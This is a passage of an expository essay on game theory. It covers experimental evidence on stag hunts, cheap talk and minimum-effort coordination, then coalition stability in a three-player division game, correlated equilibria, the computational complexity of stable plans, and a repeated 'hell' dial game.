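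Dal Bó and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people faced 16 different stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds. A larger basin generally went with more stag hunting, from 9 percent where the basin was smallest (0.09) to 97 percent where it was largest (0.77). But by the last round, half of the players chose the stag in a game where its basin was only 0.2, while 40 percent chose it in a game where the basin was 0.53, which made the stag risk-dominant.

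Risk aversion does not seem to explain the failures. Participants who earned lottery chances instead of money, a method meant to remove the effect of risk aversion, behaved much the same. But people who played just one of the games hunted the stag more often than people who played it alongside 15 other games.

### Aumann's argument about promises

An obvious remedy is for the players to talk first. Economists call talk "cheap" when it binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs. If Ann and Bob agree to play (B, B), the usual view is that their agreement is self-enforcing because (B, B) is a Nash equilibrium.

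Aumann disagreed. Ann wants Bob to choose B whatever she plans to do. His choosing B raises her payoff from 0 to 9 if she chooses B, and from 7 to 8 if she chooses A. She will therefore promise B in either case, and Bob learns nothing from the promise. Aumann concluded that an agreement on (B, B) "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

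If this is right, it also weakens the case for coalition-proof equilibrium. Clark, Kay and Sefton point out in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997) that part of that concept's appeal is the idea that players will keep an agreement to play a better equilibrium. Harsanyi's 1988 theory with Selten had put payoff dominance first, but in 1995 he wrote that Aumann's argument had convinced him to use risk dominance alone.

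Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties that make a promise credible. A promise is self-committing if the speaker, expecting to be believed, has reason to keep it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" has neither property. In Aumann's game, "I will hunt the stag" is self-committing, since Ann does best to hunt the stag if she thinks Bob will. But it is not self-signaling, because she would want Bob to believe it even if she planned to hunt rabbits.

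Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force, but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. Players can always consistently treat talk as meaningless, but Farrell and Rabin argue that in practice people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them.

That reason is weaker in Aumann's game than it first appears. If Ann promises to play B and Bob believes her, she gets 9 by keeping her word and only 8 by playing A. She therefore has reason to break her promise only if she doubts that Bob will believe it, in which case A guarantees her at least 7.

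Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the order of Ann's decisions matters. If she chooses her action before her words, what she says cannot change what she does, and Aumann's argument is compelling. If she speaks first, she can still decide to play B because she expects her words to persuade the other player. Logic alone does not determine what players will expect, so several researchers have run tests to find out.

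### When a liar has something to gain

Clark and colleagues ran an experiment at the University of Manchester to compare two games. In one game, a player who intends to play safe can gain by lying about it, and in the other, that player gains nothing. Each of the 160 participants played ten rounds, with a different opponent every time. In half of the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer. The next table gives the payoffs in points, with the safe choice labeled A and the risky one B, as in Aumann's game.

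| | Game I | Game II |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each if both choose A | 800 | 700 |
| Payoff from A when the other chooses B | 800 | 900 |
| Payoff from B when the other chooses A | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff to each if both choose B | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| (B, B) without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| (B, B) with messages | 70% | 18.5% |

In Game I, a player who intends to choose A gets 800 whatever the other does, and so has no reason to mislead anyone. In Game II, the same player gains 200 points by persuading the other to choose B, and Aumann's argument depends on this gain.

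In both games, more than 80 percent of the messages promised B. When both players promised B, both kept the promise 93 percent of the time in Game I but only 25 percent of the time in Game II. Given how others behaved in Game II, the most profitable strategy was to promise B and then choose A.

Talk may even have hurt players slightly in Game II. One player chose A and the other B in 47 percent of rounds with messages, up from 27 percent without them. The reported frequencies imply average earnings of about 649 points per round without messages and 638 with them. In Game I, messages raised average earnings from about 684 to 886.

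Game II is also a little riskier than Game I, since B is the better choice only if the other player chooses it with probability above 7/8, compared with 4/5 in Game I. But people behaved almost identically in the two games when they could not talk, so the added risk probably explains little by itself.

Honest messages were not enough either. Clark and colleagues tried a third game, in which a player choosing A earned 900 if the other also chose A but only 700 if the other chose B, so a player who intended to choose A had no reason to promise B. Players mostly kept their agreements, but only about half of the messages promised B, and many pairs agreed on (A, A). That equilibrium already paid 900 out of a possible 1,000, so players may have had too little to gain from agreeing on B instead. This part of the study had only one session with messages and one without.

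### Speaking before or after choosing

Charness found that talk had a much larger effect in games with the same incentive to mislead. At Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, one player in each pair marked A or B on a slip that read "I intend to play". The other player saw the slip, and then both chose. Participants played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. One of the three sets of payoffs was Aumann's matrix multiplied by ten, in pesetas.

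Senders promised B 95 percent of the time. After such a promise, senders and receivers each chose B 94 percent of the time. Across all messages, (B, B) occurred in 284 of 330 pairings, or 86 percent. Without messages, it occurred in 13 to 21 percent of pairings, depending on the payoffs. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness 1998), an earlier working paper, gives the overall rate without messages as 19 percent in its introduction and 16 percent in its summary table. The 16 percent figure fits the breakdown by game.

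When players could send messages, the amount of risk made surprisingly little difference. Across the three sets of payoffs, the confidence needed to justify B ranged from 2/3 to 7/8, but players reached (B, B) 84 to 88 percent of the time. In Aumann's game, they reached it 86 percent of the time with messages and 17 percent without.

To check whether the senders had simply felt bound by what they wrote, Charness ran the same procedure with a prisoner's dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time, but 90 percent of all choices were to defect, and both players cooperated in only 2 of 90 pairings. People were evidently willing to break a written promise when doing so earned them more, and receivers did not expect them to keep it.

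Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by having senders record their action before writing the message, with everyone aware of this order. Senders still claimed 82 percent of the time that they had chosen B, and about two thirds of those who had chosen A made this claim. The share of (B, B) outcomes fell to 38 percent. The six groups differed sharply, with two playing B nearly all the time, two soon playing almost nothing but A, and two remaining mixed.

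With so few groups, it is hard to tell whether messages sent after the choice helped. A cautious test that treated each group as a single observation found no significant difference from play without messages, though the published paper notes that the answer depends on the test. The same test found a significant difference between sending messages before the choice and sending them after it. This gives Farrell's distinction some support, even though the payoffs are identical either way.

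It is less clear why talk worked so much better in Barcelona than in Manchester. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that writing on paper may be more convincing than pressing a key, or that the two groups of students may have expected different things of their fellow players. The first explanation fits poorly with an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues that used the payoffs of Game I. In its later rounds, (B, B) occurred 53 percent of the time with one-way messages and 90 percent with two-way messages. But nobody has an incentive to mislead in that game, so two promises may reassure players in it even if they arouse suspicion in Aumann's.

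Together, the results contradict the claim that a self-serving promise must be uninformative, but they support the weaker claim that such a promise is easier to doubt and that some groups will doubt it.

### When everyone has to move at once

With two players, each has to trust only one other person. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit coordination games, strategic uncertainty, and coordination failure*, studied a version for larger groups, now known as the minimum-effort game. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the payoffs. Each player chooses an effort $e$ from 1 to 7. If the lowest effort in the group is $m$, the player earns, in dollars,

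$$0.60 + 0.20m - 0.10e.$$

The game resembles teamwork in which the slowest member holds up everyone else. Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

Each of the seven effort levels is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the higher the level, the better off everyone is. A player who alone raises their effort pays 10 cents more per step and leaves the minimum unchanged. A player who alone lowers it saves 10 cents per step but loses 20 because the minimum falls.

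Suppose all 15 players in a group choose the lowest effort level, 1. If 14 of them raise their effort together, the remaining player keeps the minimum at 1 and the other 14 lose money. No smaller coalition can gain either, so the profile is 14-resilient. If we considered only coalitions of up to 14 players, this equilibrium would look very secure, even though all 15 could nearly double their earnings by raising their effort together.

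Larger groups also require much more confidence in each member. Suppose each of the others independently chooses 7 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. In a group of $n$, choosing 7 earns an expected $0.10 + 1.20p^{n-1}$, compared with a certain 0.70 from choosing 1. Choosing 7 is better if

$$p^{n-1} > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With two players, $p$ has to exceed one half. With 15 players, it has to exceed about 0.95.

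Van Huyck and colleagues had groups of 14 to 16 students play the game repeatedly, without communication, seeing the group's minimum after each round. First choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 percent of the students were choosing the lowest effort. The students evidently understood the payoffs, because when the researchers removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7, the highest effort, carried no risk, 96 percent chose it by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84 percent were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds, even though nearly everyone had just been choosing 7.

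With the same payoffs, 90 percent of players in fixed pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but efforts showed no clear trend when partners changed every round. A player who keeps the same partner has a reason to choose a high effort early, even at a loss, because the partner may follow in later rounds.

Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several studies of the same kind of game. The next table shows the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round.

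| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Adding a third person already made the best outcome much rarer, and no group of six or more achieved it.

Crawford explains the pattern by supposing that people adjust towards whichever effort level has recently earned more. In a large population that plays in random pairs, a few low-effort players do little harm, because most people never meet them. High effort still earns more on average, and the population returns to it. If the whole population plays as one group, a single low-effort player lowers everyone's payoff but earns more than the rest. Others then copy that player, and the population moves away from the best equilibrium, even though no individual would gain by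 leaving it.

### Growing a large group from a small one

Real firms and communities often coordinate well despite having far more than 15 members. Weber proposed that they can do so because they start small, establish high effort, and then add people who know what the group has been doing.

To test this, he assembled groups of 12 students. In five groups, all 12 students played from the start, and the minimum fell to 1 every time. In the other sessions, two students played first while the rest waited, and newcomers then joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everybody knew. In nine of these sessions, the newcomers had seen the minimum in every earlier round. In the other three, the newcomers waited in another room and had not seen it.

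Almost every pair reached the highest effort before the group began to grow. Where newcomers knew the history, three of the nine groups were still at 7 when they reached 12 members, three were at 3, 4 or 5, and three had fallen to 1. In all three sessions where newcomers did not know the history, the minimum was 1 by the time the group had 8 members.

Knowing the history probably helps because newcomers learn what to do, and existing members, knowing this, have less reason to lower their own effort as a precaution. But the evidence is limited. When Weber treated each group as one observation, the differences between grown groups and the others were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

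Growth can also lead members to expect less effort from one another. In one session, the minimum fell by one as the group grew, and several members came to anticipate the drop and lowered their own effort. In a related experiment, Weber had participants act as managers and decide how quickly to expand their groups. All four managers expanded too fast at first and saw the minimum fall. Two started again more slowly and built groups of 12 with minimums of 6 and 7.

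### How general coordination failure is

The early results gave many economists the impression that groups usually fail to reach the best equilibrium. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the later experiments and concluded that such failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

Groups reached higher effort than in the original design when the best equilibrium paid more, when effort cost less, or when people had more rounds to experiment at low cost. In some studies, requiring people to pay to take part eliminated the failures. One plausible reason is that people who have paid do not expect one another to settle for a loss.

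Experience with varied games can help as well. In a study by Frederick Rankin and colleagues, groups of eight played 75 stag hunts in pairs. The payoff from the safe choice changed every round, and the experimenters shuffled the labels so that nobody could simply repeat an earlier choice. Even when the safe choice was risk-dominant, the share choosing the stag rose from 65 percent in the first ten rounds to about 90 percent in the last ten. By contrast, participants in a study by Dal Bó and colleagues chose the stag less often when they faced many games at once. Playing different games one after another may help people see the common principle, while seeing many at once may encourage them to compare risks.

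The evidence on communication in larger groups is mixed. Devetag and Ortmann cite an experiment by Andreas Blume and Ortmann in which simple, costless messages quickly brought groups to the best equilibrium of the minimum-effort game. But Weber cites studies in which large groups had difficulty coordinating even with communication.

These studies give good reason to think that the early failures depended on particular conditions, many of which people can change. They do not show how often such conditions occur outside the laboratory. Devetag and Ortmann acknowledge that a review of existing experiments can hardly settle how widespread coordination failure is, and that researchers have rarely based the payoffs in their experiments on data from real organizations.

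## Three players dividing a sum: when every agreement can be broken by some pair

When three players divide a fixed sum, some pair can always do better by switching to a different agreement, unlike two players who have agreed to hunt the stag. Suppose each of three players proposes a way to divide a sum of 1 among them. If at least two propose the same division, all three receive the shares it gives them. Otherwise everyone gets 0.

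If Ann, Bob and Carol all name equal thirds, they are at a Nash equilibrium, because when one of them names something else, the other two still agree and the outcome stays the same. But Ann and Bob can switch together to a split that gives them half each and Carol nothing. They each gain 1/6 of the sum, and Carol loses her third.

Nash's condition rules out very little here. Any division, even (1, 0, 0), is an equilibrium outcome if all three players name it. In another equilibrium, each player names the division that gives them the whole sum, and everybody gets nothing because no two players agree. A player who switches to someone else's division still gets 0.

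### Why no division is safe

In any division, the two players with the smallest shares have at most 2/3 between them. If they both name a division that leaves the third player with nothing, they have the full 1 to share, so both can gain. The third player cannot prevent this, because two matching votes are enough.

The next table shows one possible series of deals. At each step after the start, two players agree on a new division that gives both of them more than they had.

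| Step | Who agrees | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | Ann and Bob | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob and Carol | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Carol and Ann | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 4 | Ann and Bob | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 | Bob and Carol | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Step 5 brings back the division from step 2, so the deals can repeat forever. Every division in the table is Pareto-efficient because the players always share out the whole sum, but some pair can always gain by making a new deal.

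### The empty core

Cooperative game theory expresses the same problem through the core, the set of outcomes on which no coalition can improve for all its members. In the division game, any pair can secure 1 for itself. If $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ are the players' shares, a division in the core would have to satisfy

$$x_A + x_B \ge 1, \qquad x_B + x_C \ge 1, \qquad x_A + x_C \ge 1.$$

Adding the three conditions and dividing by two gives $x_A + x_B + x_C \ge 3/2$. The players have only 1 to divide, so the core is empty.

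The same happens in larger groups that decide by majority. If any $m$ of $n$ players can decide how to divide a sum of 1, satisfying every such coalition would take a total of at least $n/m$. For 101 players and a majority of 51, that total is almost 2. Even if 99 out of 100 players have to agree, the total is 100/99, slightly more than the 1 available.

The core is no longer empty if a division needs everyone's consent, because no smaller group can then impose one. Giving only Ann a veto also makes the core nonempty, but the only division in it is (1, 0, 0), which gives her the whole sum. If Bob had a positive share, for example, Ann and Carol could take it and split it between them.

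### Coalition-proof equilibrium

An empty core means the game has no strong equilibrium. Bernheim and colleagues proposed a milder test, coalition-proof equilibrium, which ignores joint moves that some of the players involved would then undo. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma passes this test, although it is not a strong equilibrium.

With two players, only a player acting alone can undo a joint move, so a profile passes the test if it is a Nash equilibrium and no other Nash equilibrium is better for both. Every finite two-player game has at least one such profile.

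A third player changes this. Take any Nash equilibrium of the division game in pure strategies, and suppose that Ann and Bob have the two smallest shares. They can name a new division that gives both of them more and Carol nothing. If Ann then backs out, she can get a different share only by naming whatever Carol is naming. She could have done that before, and because the original profile was an equilibrium, it would have earned her no more than her old share. She therefore keeps to the new deal, and Bob does too for the same reason. Since their deal is self-enforcing, the original profile is not coalition-proof. Profiles that are not Nash equilibria also fail, because some player gains by changing alone, so no pure profile is coalition-proof.

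Neither player gains by backing out of the pair's deal, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a player gains by backing out of mutual cooperation. The test was meant to discount deals that their own members would break, so it does not discount these.

### Replies from outside the group

When Ann and Bob agree to leave Carol with nothing, the definition requires only that neither of them would break the deal alone. It doesn't cover the possibility that Carol might offer Bob a better deal, though Ann has good reason to think about such an offer before she abandons equal thirds.

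In a three-player example from Xue (1996), *Coalitional Stability in Strategic Situations*, the players start at a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2, 1). The first two can move together to (3, 3, 0), and neither would then back out alone, so the starting point is not coalition-proof. But the third player can then change strategy to raise their own payoff from 0 to 1, which leads to (1, 4, 1). The first player ends up with 1 instead of 2, and would have refused the joint move if they had looked ahead.

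The definition can also count a further move as a deterrent when it isn't one. In an example by Michael Chwe, the only coalition-proof equilibrium pays (2, 2, 2). The first two players could move together to an outcome that pays (3, 3, 0), but this move doesn't count under the definition because the first player would then switch again, leading to (4, 4, 0). Xue objects that this second switch benefits both of the original movers, so it should encourage them. But the second player could then gain alone by moving to (0, 5, 0), and the third would respond with a move to (1, 1, 1). Players who foresaw the whole sequence would therefore still have reason to stay at (2, 2, 2), though the definition excludes the first move for a different reason.

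Xue instead proposes negotiation-proof equilibrium. Before play, any coalition may announce which strategies its members will adopt if the others keep theirs. Any other coalition may then make a counter-announcement, whether or not its members belonged to the first. A Nash equilibrium is negotiation-proof if no coalition can start a series of announcements that ends at another negotiation-proof equilibrium that all the coalition's members prefer.

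This definition refers to itself. To make sense of it, Xue uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's idea of a stable set. No outcome in a stable set beats another outcome in it, and every outcome outside the set loses to at least one inside. The division game shows how this works if one outcome beats another whenever some pair can bring it about and both members prefer it. These three divisions then form a stable set:

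$$(1/2,\ 1/2,\ 0), \qquad (1/2,\ 0,\ 1/2), \qquad (0,\ 1/2,\ 1/2).$$

None of the three divisions that give two players 1/2 each beats another, because one player receives 1/2 in both and has nothing to gain from the change. In any other division, at least two players have less than 1/2, and both would gain by splitting the sum equally between themselves.

Suppose Ann and Bob have agreed to take half each, and Carol offers Ann 0.55. If Ann accepts, Carol gets 0.45 and Bob gets nothing, so Bob and Carol would both do better by taking half each. That would leave Ann with nothing, so if she foresees it, she refuses Carol's offer. Ann and Bob's agreement holds because Bob, who is outside the new pair, could respond by making his own deal with Carol. Coalition-proof equilibrium leaves out such responses by outsiders.

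Foresight can explain why the players stop making new deals, but not which pair will form or how they will divide the sum. There are also other stable sets, in which one player always gets the same share, smaller than one half, and the other two may divide the remainder in any way.

### Agreeing on what to avoid

Another response is to stop looking for a single stable agreement. Ambrus (2006), in *Coalitional Rationalizability*, calls the division game a classic case in which coalition-based solutions do not exist. In the paper's modified version, three players vote on how to divide a dollar, and each gets an extra $100 if every division that receives a vote gives each player at least 25 cents.

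The game still has no coalition-proof equilibrium, because the players still disagree about the last quarter of the dollar. But all three gain from avoiding ungenerous proposals, whatever happens to that quarter. In Ambrus's solution, a coalition agrees to avoid certain strategies if every member expects to do better by avoiding them than by using one. The players repeat this reasoning with the remaining strategies until no coalition wants to exclude any more. Each player always has at least one strategy left, so this solution always exists. In the reward game, it leaves exactly the generous proposals.

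Ambrus also describes a game whose only coalition-proof equilibrium is an outcome that everyone wants to leave. Each player has three strategies, and in this equilibrium they all use the third. They would all be better off using only their first two strategies, in any combination. But as in the division game, some pair can break any agreement limited to those strategies, so no such agreement counts as self-enforcing, which is the only reason the worse outcome is coalition-proof.

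Ambrus's solution can leave everyone worse off. In one of the paper's examples, two players always gain from a certain joint change, but the third then has to adapt, and all three end up with less than they had at the original equilibrium. Like a single player in the prisoner's dilemma, the pair cannot commit to passing up a gain.

### Making a pair distrust itself

If pairs can break every agreement because they keep their own deals, one remedy is to weaken those deals. *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives the example of three pirates dividing 300 coins. Each pirate cooperates or defects. If exactly two defect, they take 150 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise each pirate gets 100. All three cooperating is a Nash equilibrium, but any pair gains by defecting together.

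In a variant of the game, each pirate has a third option, to betray, which matters only if exactly two pirates fail to cooperate. A pirate who betrays a defecting partner kills him and takes all 300 coins. If both betray, they kill each other and the third pirate gets everything. Two pirates who agree to defect would still get 150 coins each if both kept the deal, but the deal is no longer self-enforcing because either could get all 300 by betraying the other.

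Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can protect any Nash equilibrium in this way if payoffs in the game are bounded. The designer adds actions so that whenever a joint deviation benefits all its members, at least one of them has a reason to break it. If the equilibrium uses pure strategies, the designer only needs to let players report one another, rewarding those who catch a deviator and penalizing those who are caught. If it uses mixed strategies, nobody can tell from a single action whether a player has deviated, so the designer lets players bet on what the others will do, which makes predictable deviators lose money.

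The players never need to use the added actions at the protected equilibrium. But somebody must be able to set the rewards and penalties, and the protection works only against non-binding agreements. Two pirates who could sign an enforceable contract not to betray each other could still upset the equilibrium.

### What a shared signal adds

So far the players have chosen their strategies independently. In 1974, Aumann proposed that they could instead follow a correlated strategy. A mediator draws a strategy profile at random, using probabilities everyone knows, and privately tells each player only their own part. The plan is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying alone.

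A shared signal can create stability where independent choices cannot. Moreno and Wooders use a game in which three players each show heads or tails. If all three coins match, Ann and Bob win a penny each and Carol loses two. Otherwise Carol wins two and Ann and Bob lose one each. At every Nash equilibrium, Ann and Bob can gain by changing together. For example, if all three randomise independently, the coins match a quarter of the time, and Ann and Bob each lose half a penny on average. If they both show heads instead, they break even on average.

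Suppose instead that a signal tells Ann and Bob to both show heads half the time and both show tails the other half, while Carol randomises. Each player's expected payoff is now zero, and no coalition can do better. Ann and Bob already coordinate as well as they can, and no coalition that includes Carol can gain, because her interests are directly opposed to theirs.

But the definition of correlated equilibrium considers only disobedience by single players, just as Nash's does. Moreno and Wooders show the consequence with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve:

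| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

One correlated equilibrium assigns a probability of one third to each outcome except the crash, in which both drivers go straight. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then earns 4 on average and going straight earns 3.5, so the driver obeys. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and so earns 7 by obeying instead of 6 by swerving. Each driver's expected payoff is 5.

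Yet the two drivers could agree on a different plan, in which both swerve with probability one half and each goes straight alone with probability one quarter. This is also a correlated equilibrium, and each driver expects 5.25. But once the mediator has told a driver to go straight, that driver expects 7, the highest payoff in the game, and will not agree to change the plan.

A signal does not help in the division game, because the players' expected shares still add up to at most 1. The two who expect least can ignore the signal and name a division that gives both of them more. As long as they pick one that the third player would never name, neither can gain by backing out, for the same reason as before. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for three players who divide five coins by voting on a ranking. If at least two votes match, the player ranked first gets three coins, the second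 gets two and the last gets none. Under any plan, the player who expects least expects at most 5/3 coins and the next at most 2.5, so both gain by voting for the ranking that gives them two and three coins respectively.

### The plan that leaves the least to gain

Since some games have no stable plan at all, Liu and colleagues look for the least unstable one. Let $\pi$ be a correlated strategy, and suppose that a coalition $K$ ignores the signal and plays $s_K'$ instead. Their measure of instability is

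$$G(\pi) = \max_{K,\, s_K'} \ \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{i \in K} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[\, u_i(s_K', s_{-K}) - u_i(s) \,\big].$$

The bracketed expression is member $i$'s gain from the deviation, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the profiles the plan might select. Dividing the sum by $|K|$, the number of members, gives the coalition's average gain per member. $G(\pi)$ is the largest average gain open to any coalition. A minimum average-strong equilibrium is a plan that makes $G(\pi)$ as small as possible.

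Such a plan always exists in a finite game. A plan is a list of probabilities, one for each strategy profile, and the set of all such lists is closed and bounded. The average gain from any particular deviation changes continuously with the probabilities, so the largest of these finitely many gains does too. Karl Weierstrass proved that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its minimum, so some plan makes the largest gain as small as possible. That minimum is not guaranteed to be zero, so a coalition may still have something to gain.

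In the prisoner's dilemma, the smallest possible value of $G$ is 1/2, which the players reach if each cooperates half the time. With these payoffs, defecting gains one point whatever the other player does, so a coin toss between (C, C) and (D, D) achieves this minimum, and so does one between (C, D) and (D, C). Liu and colleagues use a version in which defecting gains 0.4 against a cooperator and 0.2 against a defector. Only the second coin toss is then optimal, because it never has both players cooperating, which is when defecting gains the most. Each player can gain 0.1 by defecting, but their combined payoff is 1.0, compared with 0.4 under mutual defection.

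The division game allows infinitely many strategies, so the existence argument does not cover it, but we can find the minimum directly. If the players share out the whole sum, any pair can raise its total by the outsider's share, an average gain of half that share per member. The next table gives the largest average gain when everybody names the same division.

| Division | Pair with the most to gain | Average gain |
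|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Any pair | 1/6 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Carol with Ann or Bob | 1/4 |
| (1, 0, 0) | Bob and Carol | 1/2 |

The minimum is 1/6. If the players share out the whole sum, somebody gets at least a third, which the other two could take and split between them. Wasting part of the sum only gives pairs more to gain. Equal thirds achieves this minimum, so it is the least unstable division. The stable set consists of half-and-half splits instead because it depends on what players expect to happen after a deviation, while the average gain measures only what a pair would gain immediately.

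The measure averages gains across a coalition's members, which makes sense if they can compensate one another, as people dividing money can. If they cannot, a deviation may have a positive average gain even though one member would lose by it and refuse to join. Even a small gain is enough to make players deviate if they care only about the payoffs and cannot bind themselves. Such players will not follow the coin toss in the prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by defecting. The plan is more useful as a target for someone who can add a modest penalty or reward.

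### How hard stable plans are to find

Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2013) prove in *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium* that, for a game with a fixed number of players, a computer can efficiently check whether a given profile is a strong equilibrium. The check has to include joint deviations in mixed strategies. In one of their examples, an equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1, and no single cell of the matrix gives both players more. But four cells give 5 to one player and 0 to the other, and the players can reach these cells by each randomising between two strategies, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5.

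Finding a strong equilibrium is much harder than checking one, and nobody knows an efficient general method for doing it. Gatti and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so such a method would also solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

A plan that minimises the largest average gain always exists, but it can be hard to compute. In a small game, a computer can find it by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The number of profiles grows very fast as players are added, and thirty players with two strategies each have more than a billion.

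Liu and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal plan is NP-hard in large games that have a compact description. This remains true if only single players can deviate. Efficient methods do exist for finding a plan from which no single player gains by switching to a fixed strategy, but such a plan only has to keep every gain at or below zero. The harder problem is to make the largest gain as low as possible, which may be below zero if following the signal is strictly better than ignoring it.

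The difficulty depends on how closely the players' interests are connected. We can represent these connections as a network that links two players if their strategies both affect the same person's payoff. The network's treewidth measures how far it is from being a tree, a network without loops. Treewidth is 1 for a tree, and one less than the number of players if everyone is linked to everyone else, as in the division game.

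Suppose that 30 people stand in a row and each is affected only by their own choice and those of their immediate neighbours. We can split the problem into 28 overlapping groups of three, with a treewidth of 2. If each person has two strategies, each group has only eight combinations to consider. Liu and colleagues' algorithm solves the groups separately and makes sure that the solutions agree wherever the groups overlap. Its running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but not with the number of players. The strong exponential time hypothesis is an unproved conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. If it is true, no algorithm can reduce this exponential growth much.

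The running time also depends on how many coalitions the algorithm has to consider, and 30 players can form more than a billion. Liu and colleagues therefore count only coalitions of one or two players in their larger experiments. They find that standard learning algorithms leave these coalitions with more to gain as games get larger. In smaller random games, where they count every coalition, the best plan that is stable against single players leaves coalitions almost as little to gain as any plan can. The learning algorithms do not find that plan, so much of the instability in those games comes from which equilibrium the algorithms reach.

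A measure closer to strong equilibrium would use the smallest gain among a coalition's members, since a deviation benefits everyone only if the member who gains least still gains. Liu and colleagues prove that minimising this quantity is NP-hard even when the treewidth is 2 and the game has few enough profiles to list them all. Their efficient method works for the average because one member's gain can then make up for another's loss.

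## One hundred dials: a harmful equilibrium that two players can break

When players divide a fixed sum, their interests conflict, so some pair can always upset their agreement. But even players who want exactly the same thing can be stuck at a terrible equilibrium if they play repeatedly. Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata) gives an extreme example in *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (2023).

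One hundred prisoners sit in separate cages, each with a dial that runs from 30 to 100. In every round, the temperature for all of them, in degrees Celsius, is the average of the 100 dials. The heat hurts but never kills, and each prisoner's payoff is minus the temperature. Turning one dial down from 100 to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees whatever the others do. If the game lasts a single round, 30 is therefore a dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose it.

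Now suppose there is no known last round and everyone follows a rule that requires 99 in the first round. After that, the rule requires 100 if anybody set a dial below the required number in the previous round, and 99 if nobody did. If all the prisoners obey, the temperature stays at 99 degrees forever.

### What one player and two players can do

The next table shows the temperature when some players stay at 30 and the rest keep to the rule.

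| Players who stay at 30 | First round | Every later round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 |
| One | 98.31 | 99.3 |
| Two | 97.62 | 98.6 |
| Three | 96.93 | 97.9 |

A prisoner who deviates alone is slightly better off in the first round and worse off in every later one, but if two deviate together, all 100 prisoners are better off in every round because they share the same heat. The profile is therefore 1-resilient but not 2-resilient. The pair's agreement is self-enforcing because, as long as one of them stays at 30, the other 98 will choose 100 anyway, so the second gains nothing by turning their dial back up.

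One of the comments on *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* compares the even worse outcomes around this equilibrium to a thin moat, which nobody can cross alone. The moat is wider at milder temperatures. If the rule normally requires $T$ degrees and still punishes with 100, $k$ players who stay at 30 bring the later rounds to $100 - 0.7k$. That is an improvement only if

$$k > \frac{100 - T}{0.7}.$$

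At 98 degrees, three players would have to move together to escape the equilibrium, and at 90 degrees, 15 would. At 31 degrees, 99 of the 100 players would have to move together, even though they could gain only one degree.

### Whether the punishment is credible

The punishers suffer as much as the person they punish, so they might not carry out the punishment. Selten's refinement, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible history, including those that should never occur. When players discount the future, it is enough to check that nobody gains by departing from the rule once and then returning to it.

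Let $\delta$ be the discount factor. There are two cases:

- **The rule requires 99.** A player who chooses 30 instead gains 0.69 degrees now. In the next round everyone chooses 100 instead of 99, which costs one degree. Obeying is at least as good if $\delta \ge 0.69$.
- **The rule requires 100.** A player who chooses 30 gains 0.70 degrees now, but the punishment then lasts another round, which again costs one degree. Obeying is at least as good if $\delta \ge 0.70$.

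The profile is therefore subgame-perfect if $\delta \ge 0.70$. If the normal temperature is 98, the punishment raises it by two degrees instead of one, so $\delta \ge 0.35$ is enough.

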